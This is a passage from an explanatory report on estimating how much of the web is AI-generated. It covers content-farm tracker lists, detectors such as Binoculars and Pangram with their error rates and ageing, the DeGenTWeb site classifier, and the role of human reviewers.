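Both trackers report how many sites they have identified to date, a total that can keep rising while the number of working farms stays flat or falls. If a tracker adds 300 sites each month and 300 others close, its list grows by 3,600 in a year, but the web has no more farms than before. GESTE (2025) described the French list as changing by nature, but neither tracker regularly publishes how many of its sites are still active.

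Closures can also inflate a list. Operators often move to a new address when someone exposes them, as Waugh reported, and a tracker who finds the new address may count the same farm twice. Other sites stop publishing but stay online. Harrison Dupré and Christian reported such a halt at Brown Brothers Media, whose sites then still belonged in a count of AI text online but no longer in a count of farms producing it. A tracker who removes a dormant site from the list also has to notice if it starts publishing again.

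Trackers may also list some sites wrongly. NewsGuard emailed the 29 sites on its first list that gave contact details, and Sadeghi and Arvanitis reported that only two confirmed using AI. Seventeen didn't reply, eight had given invalid addresses and two avoided the questions. The owner of Famadillo.com said that AI had only edited old articles that nobody read any more. Someone from ScoopEarth.com wrote in after publication to insist that people wrote all its articles. Operators have good reason to deny using AI, so these replies are weak evidence. But an error message proves only that a machine wrote one article, and NewsGuard relied on further phrases and a 2023 detector to conclude that a whole site was mostly AI-generated.

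A wrong entry matters a great deal to the site's owner, but wrong entries probably distort the totals less than missing ones. If 5% of NewsGuard's 3,006 sites didn't belong on the list, the correct figure would be about 2,850, while one overlooked network like the Serbian one could add 2,000.

### Closed lists

Outsiders can't easily check for dead sites, duplicates and mistakes, because neither tracker publishes its full list. Sadeghi and colleagues invite researchers and other institutions to ask NewsGuard for the domains. Manach has good reason to keep his list secret, because operators might move their sites if they learned he had found them. He showed several sites to the trade publication Press Gazette, but only under a non-disclosure agreement.

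Next's browser extension offers a partial way round this. It warns users when they visit a listed site, so a researcher could test Manach's coverage without seeing the list. The researcher would collect French news sites from a source that doesn't depend on Google, such as domain registration records, and use Manach's criteria to decide which were farms. Opening each farm with the extension switched on would show whether it was already on his list. If the extension flagged 120 out of 200, for example, his list of 20,000 sites would cover about 60% of French farms, and the total would be roughly 33,000.

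## Testing whether a page is machine-written

NewsGuard now relies on a detector to find sites, and nearly every academic estimate depends on one. Detectors work in two main ways. Some measure how predictable a text's wording is to a language model. Others are classifiers trained on thousands of labelled examples to tell human from machine writing.

### Measuring predictability

He and Govindan classified sites with Binoculars, a free detector that measures how predictable a text is. Hans, Schwarzschild and colleagues built it from two versions of Falcon-7B, a small open language model (*Spotting LLMs With Binoculars*, 2024).

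A language model gives a probability to every word, or piece of a word, that could come next in a text. The surprise of the word that actually follows is the negative natural logarithm of its probability, so a less probable word has a greater surprise. A word with a probability of 60% has a surprise of 0.51, and one with a probability of 10% has a surprise of 2.30. The average surprise over a whole text is the logarithm of its **perplexity**, so a predictable text has low perplexity.

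Machine-written text usually has lower perplexity than human text, because language models tend to produce likely words. But perplexity also depends on the subject. Hans and colleagues asked GPT-4 for a few sentences about a capybara that is an astrophysicist. The result had higher perplexity than the average human text, because "capybara" and "astrophysicist" rarely appear together. A detector that used perplexity alone would have classified it as human-written.

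Binoculars corrects for the subject with **cross-perplexity**. At each point in the text, a second model predicts the next word, and the program works out how surprising those predictions are, on average, to the first model. This gives a baseline for how much surprise to expect from a machine at that point. The score is a ratio:

Binoculars score = log-perplexity / log-cross-perplexity

Suppose a sentence begins "The cat sat on the" and only three words could follow.

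| Next word | Probability in the first model | Surprise to the first model | Probability in the second model |
|---|---|---|---|
| mat | 60% | 0.51 | 50% |
| sofa | 30% | 1.20 | 30% |
| piano | 10% | 2.30 | 20% |

The baseline is 0.5 × 0.51 + 0.3 × 1.20 + 0.2 × 2.30, or about 1.08. The ratio is 0.51 / 1.08 = 0.47 if the writer chose "mat" and 2.13 if the writer chose "piano". In practice, the program averages over the whole text before dividing, so one odd word makes little difference. Chatbots choose words like "mat" more consistently than people do, so a low score suggests a machine. Human text averages around 1, and Binoculars classes anything below 0.901 as machine-written. The capybara text scored 0.73, despite its high perplexity.

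Binoculars needs no examples of machine writing, so it can catch text from models its makers never tested. In their own tests on news, creative writing and student essays, it caught over 90% of ChatGPT's texts and wrongly flagged 0.01% of the human ones. Those tests used ChatGPT running on GPT-3.5, which is now a very old model.

### Learning from examples

Pangram Labs sells a trained classifier. Pangram describes it as a kind of map on which texts in similar styles lie close together, with human and machine writing in separate clusters. The company doesn't publish its commercial models, but it has released a related family called EditLens. Thai, Emi and colleagues (2025), in *EditLens*, explained how they made the training data:

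1. They collected human texts from before 2022, including reviews, short stories, educational webpages and news articles.
2. They had three language models write a counterpart to each human text, and also edit the human texts according to a set of 303 instructions.
3. They measured how far each edited text had moved from the original, using a numerical comparison of the two. Tiny changes, such as an added comma, still counted as human writing.

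EditLens learns to estimate the amount of AI editing from the final text alone, since nobody has the original draft of a real webpage. Its training set has about 60,000 examples, and the whole dataset cost roughly $530 to make. It outputs a score between 0 and 1, and users choose thresholds to turn scores into labels. *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (2026) gives the cut-offs for one open EditLens model: below 0.16 is human, 0.16 to 0.63 is edited, and above 0.63 is generated. Raising a threshold reduces false alarms but lets more machine text through.

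Thai (2026) writes in *Introducing Pangram 3.2* that the commercial versions 3.0 to 3.2 use the same architecture. Pangram also uses "hard-negative mining", which means searching for human texts that the detector gets wrong and training it further on them.

EditLens correctly labelled 90.2% of a test set of human, edited and generated texts, against 73.0% for an older version of Pangram and 48.5% for Binoculars. But Thai and colleagues made the test set the same way as the training data, which favours their model. Visokay and colleagues ran Open Pangram, an EditLens model, on their 5.1 million pages. It caught about 90% of fully machine-written English text when they included EditLens's own test data, but only 72.5% when they excluded it.

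Open Pangram and Binoculars each caught about 72% to 73% of the machine-written text in RAID, a large public benchmark. They differed much more on a collection of 258 texts that people wrote together with a model, of which Open Pangram flagged 94.2% and Binoculars 34.1%. Each detector therefore suits the definition its users chose. Visokay and colleagues, who used Open Pangram, want to count AI-edited pages, while He and Govindan, who used Binoculars, want to leave them out.

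### What human readers can do

He and Govindan ruled out checking their results by hand because most people are unreliable at spotting machine-written text. People who use chatbots heavily can be much better at it. Jenna Russell, Marzena Karpinska and Mohit Iyyer compared five such experts, all with experience of analysing language, with five detectors. eSchool News (2025) reported that Pangram, with a success rate of 99.3%, was the only detector to beat every expert. Binoculars and Pangram's commercial rival GPTZero therefore each failed to beat at least one expert.

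But experts work too slowly to survey the web. Thai and colleagues hired three people with long experience of AI text to compare edited versions of short passages, and each spent about six hours on 100 comparisons. At that pace, one person working full-time would need about 150 years to review Visokay and colleagues' sample.

Human readers are more useful for checking pages a detector has flagged. They can also give reasons for their judgment, such as an invented reporter or a leftover chatbot phrase, whereas Binoculars produces only a score. NewsGuard's analysts do this kind of checking.

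### The makers' figures and outside tests

*Pangram 4 Technical Report* (Glickenhaus, Thai and colleagues, 2026) reports that Pangram's detector wrongly flags 0.0041% of human-written text and misses 0.34% of machine-written text. These figures come from the company's own benchmarks, according to The Decoder's *Pangram says its new AI text detector makes only one mistake*. For academic essays, Pangram's *All About False Positives in AI Detectors* compares Pangram's false-positive rate of 0.004% with the 0.51% that its competitor Turnitin reports. The two companies measured those rates on different essays, so the comparison is rough.

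Several outside groups have tested Pangram. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, used 1,992 human passages from before 2020 (news, blogs, novels, résumés and two kinds of review) and matching passages written by four language models. Epoch AI, a research group, collected 495 passages by 99 published writers and had three 2026 models write new passages in response to short requests. *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026) tested it on 5,000 human-written scientific abstracts and on abstracts rewritten by language models. Visokay and colleagues ran Pangram 4 on 20,100 webpages from before 2022 and, separately, on RAID.

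| Test material | Detector | Human text wrongly flagged | Machine text missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six genres, 2025 | Pangram | 0% | 1.3% to 2.7% |
| | GPTZero | 0.7% | 0.3% to 2.9% |
| | Originality.ai | 0.1% | 2.7% to 37% |
| Blogs, fiction and science, 2026 | Pangram 3.3.2 | 0% | 0% |
| | GPTZero | 0% | 0.7% |
| | Originality.ai | 3.8% | 0.3% |
| Scientific abstracts, 2026 | Pangram 3.3.2 | 0.02% | 26.5% to 45.2% |
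| Old webpages and RAID, 2026 | Pangram 4 | 0.01% | about 13% |

The ranges for the six genres cover the four language models, and the range for the abstracts covers four scientific fields. The 13%, which Visokay and colleagues didn't report directly, follows from their finding that Pangram 4 missed 36% of the RAID texts that Open Pangram had missed and 4% of those that Open Pangram had caught.

All four tests support the claim that Pangram rarely flags human writing. The small ones can't confirm a rate as low as the company's 0.0041%, since finding no errors in 495 passages only shows that the true rate is probably below 0.6%. The test on old webpages is more informative, because Pangram 4 flagged two of 20,100 pages and the company's rate would predict about one. That difference is too small to matter when estimating how much of the web is machine-written.

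The company's figure for missed text is a much less reliable guide to the web, because miss rates depend heavily on the kind of machine text tested. In Epoch AI's test, Pangram caught every passage that a model wrote in its ordinary style but missed 10% of those in less typical styles. GPTZero missed 11% of the less typical passages, and Originality.ai missed 18%. Pangram missed a larger share of the rewritten abstracts, even though the researchers counted a miss only when it called an abstract fully human.

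Error rates can also depend on how the detector's threshold is chosen. Jabarian and Imas used the test passages themselves to choose the best threshold for each genre, and with those thresholds they reported error rates close to zero for Pangram on medium and long passages. The rates in the table use a fixed threshold of 0.5, which is closer to what a researcher would do with pages of unknown origin.

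Researchers also have to decide whether a "mixed" verdict counts as AI. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) found that Pangram rarely labelled essays from before ChatGPT "AI", but that its false-positive rate was much higher if "mixed" counted too. Visokay and colleagues counted mixed verdicts and still found only two false positives, so the effect of counting them may depend on the software version or the type of text.

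### Why webpages are harder than benchmarks

Most benchmarks consist of clean prose, such as essays or news stories. A webpage also has menus, cookie notices, product lists and legal footers. Researchers use extraction software to isolate the main text, but some of the other material remains.

Visokay and colleagues set Open Pangram's threshold so that the detector wrongly flagged 1% of the human texts in an English benchmark. On webpages from before 2022, which should contain almost no machine-written text, it flagged 4.5% of the English-only pages and 28.5% of the bilingual ones. The false alarms clustered on particular sites, which suggests the sites' templates caused them. He and Govindan saw a similar problem with another detector, Binoculars, on an HP shopping site where the extraction software had left disclaimers in the text.

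Many pages are also too short to test. In one dataset, Binoculars misses 4% of machine-written texts of 256 tokens (the words and pieces of words that a model reads), but 20% of texts half that long. He and Govindan therefore skip pages with fewer than 200 tokens, or roughly 150 words. Of the 50 million pages they drew from recent Common Crawl archives, only 32% had that much English text. We can infer little from their results about a plumber's site that has just a phone number and two sentences on each page. Jabarian and Imas found that Pangram mostly worked on passages under 50 words, though in a tiny sample it missed 22% of the very short news items by Claude Opus 4.

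Famous texts cause a different error. A language model has usually seen them many times in training, so it can predict nearly every word, which makes them look machine-written. The US Constitution gets a Binoculars score of 0.76, well inside the machine range, and three of the 11 famous texts that Hans and colleagues tried scored below the threshold for human writing. The method of He and Govindan wrongly classified htmlbible.com as AI-dominant because it hosts the Bible.

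Detectors are weaker outside English. On a benchmark of texts in nine languages, Binoculars detected 15% of the non-English machine text, Open Pangram detected 36% and Pangram 4 detected 71%. The benchmark includes German, Italian, Russian and Chinese but not French or Spanish, so it gives no direct evidence about the farms on Manach's list. Still, the weaker results outside English make Manach's refusal to use detectors look more reasonable.

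Many of the articles on the French farms are machine translations of originals that people wrote, so even the correct label for them is debatable.

Documents of mixed authorship are also hard to label. *Claiming to Detect AI-Written Texts* (2026) describes running the detector Pangram 4.1 on a 2024 paper that attributes many of its passages to ChatGPT. Pangram rated the 2024 paper 93% human, and some of the ChatGPT passages were in sections it labelled human with high confidence. In other trials, identical sentences changed category when the surrounding text changed. These examples are too few to establish an error rate, but they are a reason to be cautious about claims that a given percentage of an article is AI-generated.

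### How detectors age

Detectors get worse as language models change. In April 2025, He and Govindan made 45 test sites with an AI website builder from the web hosting company Wix, and their Binoculars-based method caught nearly all of them. After Wix overhauled the builder in September 2026, the researchers made 67 new sites, and the method caught none. Binoculars classes text that scores below 0.901 as machine-written. The median page scored 0.86 on the old sites and 0.97 on the new ones, which is close to the human average.

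To check whether newer language models could be the cause, He and Govindan had nine models from 2026 write seven sites each. The method missed every site by Kimi K3, Claude Opus 5.5 and three OpenAI models (GPT-5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6.1 Sol), and most of those by Claude Sonnet 5.5. It missed between 0% and 29% of the sites by each of the other three models, MiniMax M2.5, GLM-5 and DeepSeek V3.2. The best alternative among the open detectors still missed 43% of the new Wix sites.

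Pangram's commercial detector did far better than Binoculars. He and Govindan ran it on 660 blog posts from the new Wix sites and 660 webpages from 2014, and it classified all 1,320 correctly. Binoculars would have misclassified at least 37.5% of those pages even with the best possible threshold.

An ageing detector can make AI text seem to decline when it is spreading. In He and Govindan's data, 2.0% of the sites first archived in late 2022 were AI-dominant. The share climbed to 25.0% for sites from early 2025, then dipped. The researchers suspect that site owners had switched to newer models that Binoculars misses. Their results can't show whether the true share fell, but the Wix test makes a real fall seem doubtful.

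Trained classifiers also become outdated. Jabarian and Imas included an open detector trained on text from GPT-2, a 2019 model. At a threshold of 0.5, it wrongly flagged 95% of the human passages. In the test on scientific abstracts, Pangram's miss rate depended strongly on which version of a language model had rewritten them.

Pangram updates its detector regularly. It introduced version 3.2 in February 2026 and version 4 in July, and version 4.1 was in use by November. These updates keep the detector useful, but they complicate comparisons over time. Suppose that 20% of webpages are machine-written throughout the year and that the detector never flags a human-written page. If the old version catches 70% of the machine-written pages and the new one catches 95%, the flagged share rises from 14% to 19% even though the true share hasn't changed. Researchers can avoid this by running the new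 version on their old samples as well, provided they kept the text and can pay for a second test. They also need to record which version they used because, as Epoch AI notes, companies can update their detectors without notice.

### The price of a better detector

He and Govindan spent about $100 running Pangram on the 1,320 pages, or 7.6 cents a page. They test 15 pages on each site, so testing 100,000 sites would cost more than $100,000. Binoculars did the same amount of work for about $300 on a rented processor.

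Because of that gap, they kept Binoculars for their main survey even though they knew it missed text from newer models. They treat the resulting figure, 20.9% of sites, as a minimum. Visokay and colleagues instead ran Open Pangram on every page and paid for Pangram 4 only on the 20,100 old pages and some benchmarks. They cut each old page to 750 words because the company charges by the word. Open Pangram processed about 30 texts a second on their equipment, fast enough to finish the full sample in two days.

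Switching to another commercial detector wouldn't save much money. Jabarian and Imas put the average price per passage at 2.3 cents for Pangram, 4.2 cents for Originality.ai and 5.7 cents for GPTZero.

Some questions are still cheap to answer with a commercial detector. At 7.6 cents a page, testing 2,000 randomly chosen pages would cost about $150. If the detector flagged 20% of them, the margin of error from sampling alone would be about 1.8 percentage points either way. The cost becomes prohibitive when researchers need to classify each of 100,000 sites or compare many small groups of pages month by month. Studies of content farms usually need that kind of detail, so they are the most likely to use an older detector.

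### Dependence on one company

Max Spero and Bradley Emi founded Pangram in 2023, and it has since become popular with journalists and academics, according to Columbia Journalism Review. Much of the evidence on AI content now depends on the company's work. Its software finds sites for NewsGuard. Pew Research Center used Open Pangram, as did Visokay and colleagues. Spero, Emi and their colleague Katherine Thai co-wrote the audit of American newspapers with five others, including its lead author, Jenna Russell, who also co-wrote the Pangram 4 report. *Hitting a Moving Target* (2026), an academic study of how detectors perform as models change, acknowledges free access to Pangram's detectors.

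None of this shows that the results are wrong. A detector company has a commercial interest in public concern about AI text, but it would also lose customers if it often labelled human writing as AI-generated. The more serious risk is that these measurements all miss the same text. If Pangram's models miss most machine-translated news, for example, then NewsGuard's list and the web-wide estimates will all be too low, and their agreement won't show that they are accurate.

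Visokay and colleagues found direct evidence that Pangram 4 and Open Pangram share errors. Pangram 4 was nine times as likely to miss a RAID text if Open Pangram had also missed it. They therefore left Pangram 4 out of their main estimate, because treating it as independent evidence would have overstated the result's certainty. The errors of Open Pangram and Binoculars overlap much less. Of 1.77 million English pages from before 2022, both detectors wrongly flagged 5,278, close to the 5,422 expected by chance.

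The outside tests address some of the concerns about Pangram. Jabarian and Imas, Epoch AI, and He and Govindan all chose their own test material, and Jabarian and Imas declared no conflict of interest. Their results support Pangram's claim that its false-positive rate is low. They provide much weaker evidence on how much machine text it misses, especially in languages other than English.

Binoculars is becoming less useful as a check on Pangram because it fails on text from many of the newest models. General-purpose chatbots might replace it. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (2026) tested whether several of them could tell if a human or an AI wrote a text, and found that they rarely mistook human writing for AI. In the same test, Pangram 4.1 wrongly flagged 0.00% of the human documents and detected 96.7% of the fully machine-written ones.

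Researchers can also test a detector without using a second one by making pages whose origin they know, as He and Govindan did with 67 sites, all in English and all built with Wix. A test that better matched the farms on the trackers' lists would include translated news articles and rewritten agency copy in several languages. Researchers would have to repeat it whenever the popular language models changed.

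## Judging a whole site from its pages

A detector that often gets single pages wrong can still be accurate about a whole website, because most sites have many pages to test and their owners tend to produce those pages in the same way, either by hand or with a language model. If a detector wrongly flags one recipe on a hand-written cookery site as AI-generated, its results for the other recipes will usually outweigh the mistake. He and Govindan's system, DeGenTWeb, relies on this to classify websites in bulk.

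### Fifteen pages instead of one

Suppose a detector wrongly flags 5% of human-written pages. A researcher tests 15 pages from each site and calls the site machine-written if the detector flags at least eight. If the errors are independent, meaning that a mistake on one page makes a mistake on the next no more likely, the chance of exactly *k* false alarms on a human-written site is

C(15, *k*) × 0.05^*k* × 0.95^(15 − *k*)

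where C(15, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* pages out of 15. For eight pages this is 6,435 × 0.05^8 × 0.95^7, or about 0.000000176. Adding the chances for nine to 15 pages brings the total to 0.000000183, or about one site in 5.5 million. The risk for a single page is one in 20.

The same rule also works when the detector misses some pages. If the detector catches only 70% of machine-written pages, it will still flag at least eight out of 15 pages on 95% of machine-written sites.

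The benefit of testing several pages depends on how the researcher combines the results. If the researcher classified a site as AI-generated whenever one page was flagged, the false-positive rate would rise from 5% per page to 54% per site, because any of the 15 tested pages on a human-written site could be wrongly flagged. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* found a milder version of this effect. Its false-positive rates were higher per applicant than per essay because applicants submit several essays each.

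### Why errors cluster

In practice, errors on the same site are not independent, because its pages share a template. If the detector wrongly flags a repeated product disclaimer as machine writing, it may do so on every page. Suppose it flags 90% of pages on the 4% of human-written sites whose template triggers it, and 1.5% of pages on the rest. The average false-positive rate per page is still about 5%. But nearly all the sites with the bad template will fail the eight-page test, so the risk for a human-written site is about 4%, not one in 5.5 million.

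An author's style can have the same effect as a template. *Who Wrote This?* (Schnell, 2026) describes a test in which Weixin Liang and colleagues ran seven detectors on 91 English essays by non-native speakers. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61.3% of the essays. If their errors had been independent, all seven would have flagged the same essay about three times at most, but they did so 18 times. Those detectors are now old, but if a blogger's style causes a detector to wrongly flag one page, it will probably do the same on all 15.

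Missed pages also cluster by site, because an operator often uses one language model for a whole site. If the detector can't recognise that model's writing, testing more pages won't help, which is why DeGenTWeb missed all 67 of the newer Wix sites. Adding a second detector may not help much either, since Visokay and colleagues found that detectors tend to miss the same AI text, even among texts of similar length.

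### How DeGenTWeb works

He, Govindan and Madhyastha (2025), in *Did I Just Browse A Website Written by LLMs?*, had already noted that detectors struggle with web pages, so much of DeGenTWeb consists of cleaning and filtering:

1. It takes a random sample of pages from the site, up to 20 in the Common Crawl survey.
2. It extracts the main text of each page with a program called Trafilatura, which removes menus, recommendations and other repeated material.
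3. It drops pages with fewer than 200 tokens of English text, and pages on which more than half the text also appears elsewhere on the site.
4. It applies a quality filter to remove pages that aren't ordinary prose.
5. If at least 15 pages remain, it runs Binoculars on each of them.
6. It summarises the page scores as nine numbers, and a classifier uses these to decide whether the site is AI-dominant.

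The quality filter comes from Dolma, a collection of text for training language models. It rejects pages that repeat the same phrases, contain many symbols or consist almost entirely of bullet points. A page must also contain at least two of eight very common words, such as "the" and "of". He and Govindan relaxed some of the rules because website footers caused the filter to reject good pages.

The nine numbers are the 10th, 20th and so on up to the 90th percentile of the site's Binoculars scores. A fifth of the pages score below the 20th percentile, for example. Percentiles keep information that a count of flagged pages loses. Suppose one site has eight pages that score 0.89 and seven that score 1.05, while another has eight at 0.75 and seven at 0.92. Binoculars flags pages that score below 0.901, so it flags eight on each site. But the first site's flagged pages are borderline and the rest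 look clearly human, while the second site's flagged pages are far inside the machine range and the rest score just above the threshold.

The classifier is a linear support vector machine. It multiplies each of the nine percentiles by a weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a cut-off. A training algorithm chooses the weights that separate the known human sites from the known AI sites by the widest margin. The classifier has only nine inputs and a linear boundary, which limits how closely it can fit the quirks of a small training set.

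### Building sites with known answers

No collection of websites of known origin existed for training and testing the classifier, so He and Govindan assembled one of 144 sites, described in an earlier version of the paper. They took 30 company sites from the Russell 2000 stock index and 30 personal blogs from the IndieWeb community, assuming their owners would not risk their reputations by publishing machine-written text. They then made an AI counterpart for each site, using the website builders Wix for the companies and B12 for the blogs. They had ChatGPT suggest a similar name and 30 blog posts for each new site. The remaining 24 sites were well-regarded blogs and further AI sites. The researchers kept the sites they had made off the public web so that they wouldn't end up in Common Crawl.

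The classifier was tested on kinds of site it hadn't seen. It was trained on the company sites and tested on the others, then trained on the personal blogs and tested on the rest. Average accuracy rose from 86.9% with one page per site to 98.7% with 15.

The researchers later made harder cases, including 328 sites whose text a language model had polished and "body-swap" pages, for which a model wrote new text from a short description of the original. They didn't keep the exact prompts for 200 of the polished sites and eight of the body-swap sites, so nobody can fully reproduce that part of the test.

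A much larger test used websites from before ChatGPT, which should almost all be human-written. In the earlier version, the system wrongly classified 0.29% of 35,856 such sites. On a sample of 2,354 old sites in the same version, the filters reduced the false-positive rate from 12.9% to 0.30%. If the detector's errors were independent, it would have to flag about 36% of human-written pages to produce the 12.9% rate under the eight-page rule, so it is more likely that the errors were clustered on particular sites.

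The current version of DeGenTWeb has a false-positive rate of 0.12%. It misses about 1.5% to 2.6% of AI-dominant sites with text from 2025-era models. The researchers measured those miss rates on sites they generated themselves, and an operator who lightly edits each article might well escape detection more often.

### One new site in five

In He and Govindan's Common Crawl sample, 2.0% of sites first archived in late 2022 were AI-dominant. The share rose to 25.0% for sites first archived in early 2025, then fell to 20.9% for those from January to July 2026, probably because the Binoculars detector misses text from newer models.

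These percentages describe newly arrived sites rather than all existing ones. Of the 117,069 sites from all periods that the researchers could judge, 7.3% were AI-dominant. The 2026 group contained 2,839 sites, which gives a margin of error of about 1.5 percentage points from sampling alone. The choice of method and sample can matter more. The earlier version of the paper put the share for early 2025 at 29.4%, more than four points above the current figure.

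The researchers also can't tell when a site opened, so they estimate it from the earliest archive date among its sampled pages. A site dated to October 2022 could have added its AI text in 2024. This may explain why the share of late-2022 sites flagged as AI-generated is well above the false-positive rate, even though ChatGPT launched only on 30 November that year.

Reused old domains also complicate the trend. If the sample for such a site includes one of its old pages, the site counts as old and doesn't add to the 20.9%.

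Some established sites have also moved towards AI text without becoming AI-dominant. In the earlier version, He and Govindan looked at 26,749 sites with at least four pages from before ChatGPT's launch and four from after. They counted a site as having changed if at least three quarters of its newer pages scored as more machine-like than three quarters of its older ones. 3,525 sites (13.2%) met this condition. When they shuffled the dates at random, an average of 256 sites did, so chance explains very little of the change. The classifier usually leaves such sites out because it looks for an overwhelming majority of AI pages.

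### AI-dominant sites in search results

He and Govindan also tested sites that people might come across. They searched Bing for the titles of 10,000 random articles from the how-to site WikiHow and collected the top 20 results for each. Of the sites they could judge, 13.6% were AI-dominant. At least one AI-dominant site appeared in the top ten results for 43.8% of the searches.

The second figure is less alarming than it sounds, because the ten results for each query give it ten chances to include an AI-dominant site. If about 5.6% of results led to such sites and they were spread at random, 43.8% of queries would have at least one in the top ten. But the true figure could be higher, because the researchers could judge fewer than a third of the sites in the results, at least in the earlier version, and an unjudged site can't count towards the 43.8%.

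Bing didn't seem to rank AI-dominant sites much lower than others. Their median rank in the earlier version was 11, compared with 10 for other sites. The researchers chose Bing because the results from its programming interface matched those on its website, which wasn't true of Google. The figures are little evidence of how AI-dominant sites rank on Google, or in searches for news, where the content farms on the trackers' lists mostly compete.

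### Who owns the sites

According to He and Govindan, 79.6% of the AI-dominant sites had a clear financial incentive to attract visitors. Selling a service counts as such an incentive, so the figure can include ordinary businesses, such as a dentist's practice, as well as content farms. In the earlier version, the figure was 78.8% for AI-dominant sites from Common Crawl and 55.8% for the others. Much of the difference came from personal and organisational sites, which were rarely AI-dominant.

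AI-dominant sites did less to keep an audience. Among publishers, 4.9% of the AI-dominant sites had donation or newsletter links, compared with 13.3% of the other sites. They were also less likely to use the more selective advertising platforms (9.0% versus 14.7%).

Shared advertising accounts show that some owners run several sites. In the earlier version, 1,136 AI-dominant sites had an AdSense ID or an affiliate tag, which is a code that identifies whom a shop should pay for a referral. Of these, 155 shared an ID or tag with at least one other AI-dominant site. Twelve of the 69 shared IDs and tags also appeared on sites that weren't AI-dominant, so some owners use language models for only part of their business.

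Researchers cannot detect most networks from a random sample of sites. If an operator has 100 sites and the sample includes one site in every 100, it will contain on average one of that operator's sites, with no others to connect it to.

They also looked for sites built with identical combinations of web software, and found 270 groups. Only 36 of those groups had a further link, such as a shared advertising ID, email address or custom footer, so matching software is a reason to investigate common ownership but doesn't prove it. Connected sites can also use different software. In the largest AdSense cluster, 14 of the sites used six different combinations.

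### From AI-dominant sites to content farms

He and Govindan used a language model to categorize each site by purpose from up to five of its pages and to quote evidence for its choice. The table combines the Common Crawl and Bing samples.

| Main purpose | AI-dominant sites | Other sites |
|---|---|---|
| Services, such as plumbers and clinics | 3,578 (36%) | 4,021 (29%) |
| Publishing | 2,933 (29%) | 3,187 (23%) |
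| Online shops | 1,429 (14%) | 1,346 (10%) |
| Affiliate and search-marketing content | 985 (10%) | 882 (6%) |
| Online software | 343 (3%) | 434 (3%) |
| Personal or organisational | 227 (2%) | 2,811 (20%) |
| Other | 575 (6%) | 1,170 (8%) |

Content farms would mostly fall under publishing or affiliate content, which together make up 39% of the AI-dominant sites. The researchers found no ads or affiliate links on 1,506 of the publishing sites, including guides to tyres, crystals and Microsoft Word. Some of these may be hobbies or unfinished projects, while others may carry ads that the crawler didn't detect. Excluding all 1,506 reduces the share to 24%.

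If the same mix applied to the newly archived sites, between 5% and 8% of them would be possible content farms, rather than 20.9%. This rough estimate is probably still too high. How-to searches bring up many publishers, so the Common Crawl sample alone would contain fewer, and some of the publishers may disclose their use of AI.

### The sites that nobody could judge

He and Govindan sampled about 1.3 million sites, but only 117,069 of them, or 9%, had enough English prose on enough pages to be counted. The English requirement would have excluded Manach's French farms.

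The researchers call their estimate a lower bound, which is reasonable for English sites with at least 15 pages of prose. Binoculars misses text from many newer models, and the classifier leaves out sites that mix AI articles with a large archive of human-written ones. False positives raise the estimate, but at a rate of 0.12% they would account for only about three of the 2,839 newest sites.

The argument doesn't extend to the whole web. About 8,500 sites, or 7.3% of those judged, were AI-dominant. The AI-dominant share of the full sample would be 0.7% if none of the unjudged sites were AI-dominant and 92% if all of them were. Neither extreme is plausible, but the study provides no direct evidence of where the share falls between them.

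In the ten-site web, the filter can distort the measured share of AI-dominant sites in either direction. The content farm and the four small firms' sites are machine-written, so the true share is 50%. DeGenTWeb would drop the firms' sites because they have only five pages each, leaving one AI-dominant site among six, or 17%. If people had written the firms' pages instead, the true share would be 10%, and dropping those sites would raise the measured share to 17%.

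Content farms are probably more common among the judged sites than on the web as a whole. They need a lot of text to attract visitors, so they usually pass the filter, while empty domains and one-page business sites don't. DeGenTWeb also counts each subdomain as a separate site, so a company with its blog and shop on separate subdomains can count twice.

### What a human reviewer adds

A human reviewer can check many things that DeGenTWeb doesn't, such as whether a site discloses its use of AI, whether its reporters exist and who owns it. A reviewer would see within seconds that htmlbible.com, which the classifier wrongly labelled AI-dominant, contains the Bible. Manach told Jordaan that at least a quarter of the first 75 or so sites he and his students identified consisted of plagiarised news articles. A text detector can't identify this kind of copying, because human writing still looks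 human when it is copied.

Reviewers can also ask a site for an explanation. In its policy on its own use of AI, NewsGuard says its analysts try to contact a site before concluding that it fails any of the company's rating criteria. NewsGuard also describes the AI classifier as "one factor" and promises that analysts never rely entirely on detection tools.

It is less clear how much the analysts can overrule the software, because NewsGuard leaves measuring AI text to Pangram's tool. An analyst can easily reject a site that discloses its AI use. But if the site's text seems human-written, the analyst has to decide whether to trust the score or their own judgment, and NewsGuard hasn't published a rule for such cases.

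### What reviewers don't publish

NewsGuard hasn't said how many of the sites proposed by Pangram's software its analysts reject, so readers can't tell how much its total of 3,006 depends on the analysts' judgment. If the software proposed 3,100 sites and the analysts removed 94, their judgment would have had little effect on the total. If it proposed 6,012 and they removed half, the total would depend heavily on their judgment, and a slightly stricter team might produce a much shorter list.

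NewsGuard also hasn't published how often two analysts reach the same verdict on a site. Simple agreement rates can be misleading because reviewers who accept most sites will often agree by chance. If two reviewers each accepted 80 of 100 candidates at random, they would agree on about 68. Researchers therefore often use **Cohen's kappa**, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. If the reviewers agreed on 74 sites, kappa would be (0.74 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or only about 0.19.

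Vague criteria can produce very low agreement. *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text* (2025) had three annotators decide whether news articles were "slop". Kappa for the three pairs of annotators was −0.15, 0.06 and 0.29, so one pair agreed less often than chance would predict. The annotators attributed some of their differences to editing style. They were judging quality, which is harder to judge consistently than whether a site has a disclosure or a fake reporter, so NewsGuard's analysts probably agree more often. But the result is a reason to doubt that raters would agree on categories such as DoubleVerify's "AI slop", and perhaps on NewsGuard's test for human oversight.

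Manach's list depends on even fewer people. A developer of Next's browser extension told a user that Manach adds the sites by hand, with nothing automated, according to *Alerte sur les sites GenAI のレビュー*, BrowserTotal's copy of the extension's review page. Because one person makes the decisions, there is no agreement rate to report.

Next has disclosed a little about its mistakes. In April 2025 the extension had a list of 34 domains that it should never flag, and the list later grew to 41, according to Mozilla's *Đánh giá cho Alerte sur les sites GenAI*. The developer said these were false positives that users had reported or the team had found, and that it was impossible to eliminate false positives completely. If all 34 had come from Manach's list, which had reached 1,000 sites a couple of months earlier, they would be about 3% of it. The true rate may be lower, because some of the errors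 may have come from other organisations' blacklists, which the extension also uses.

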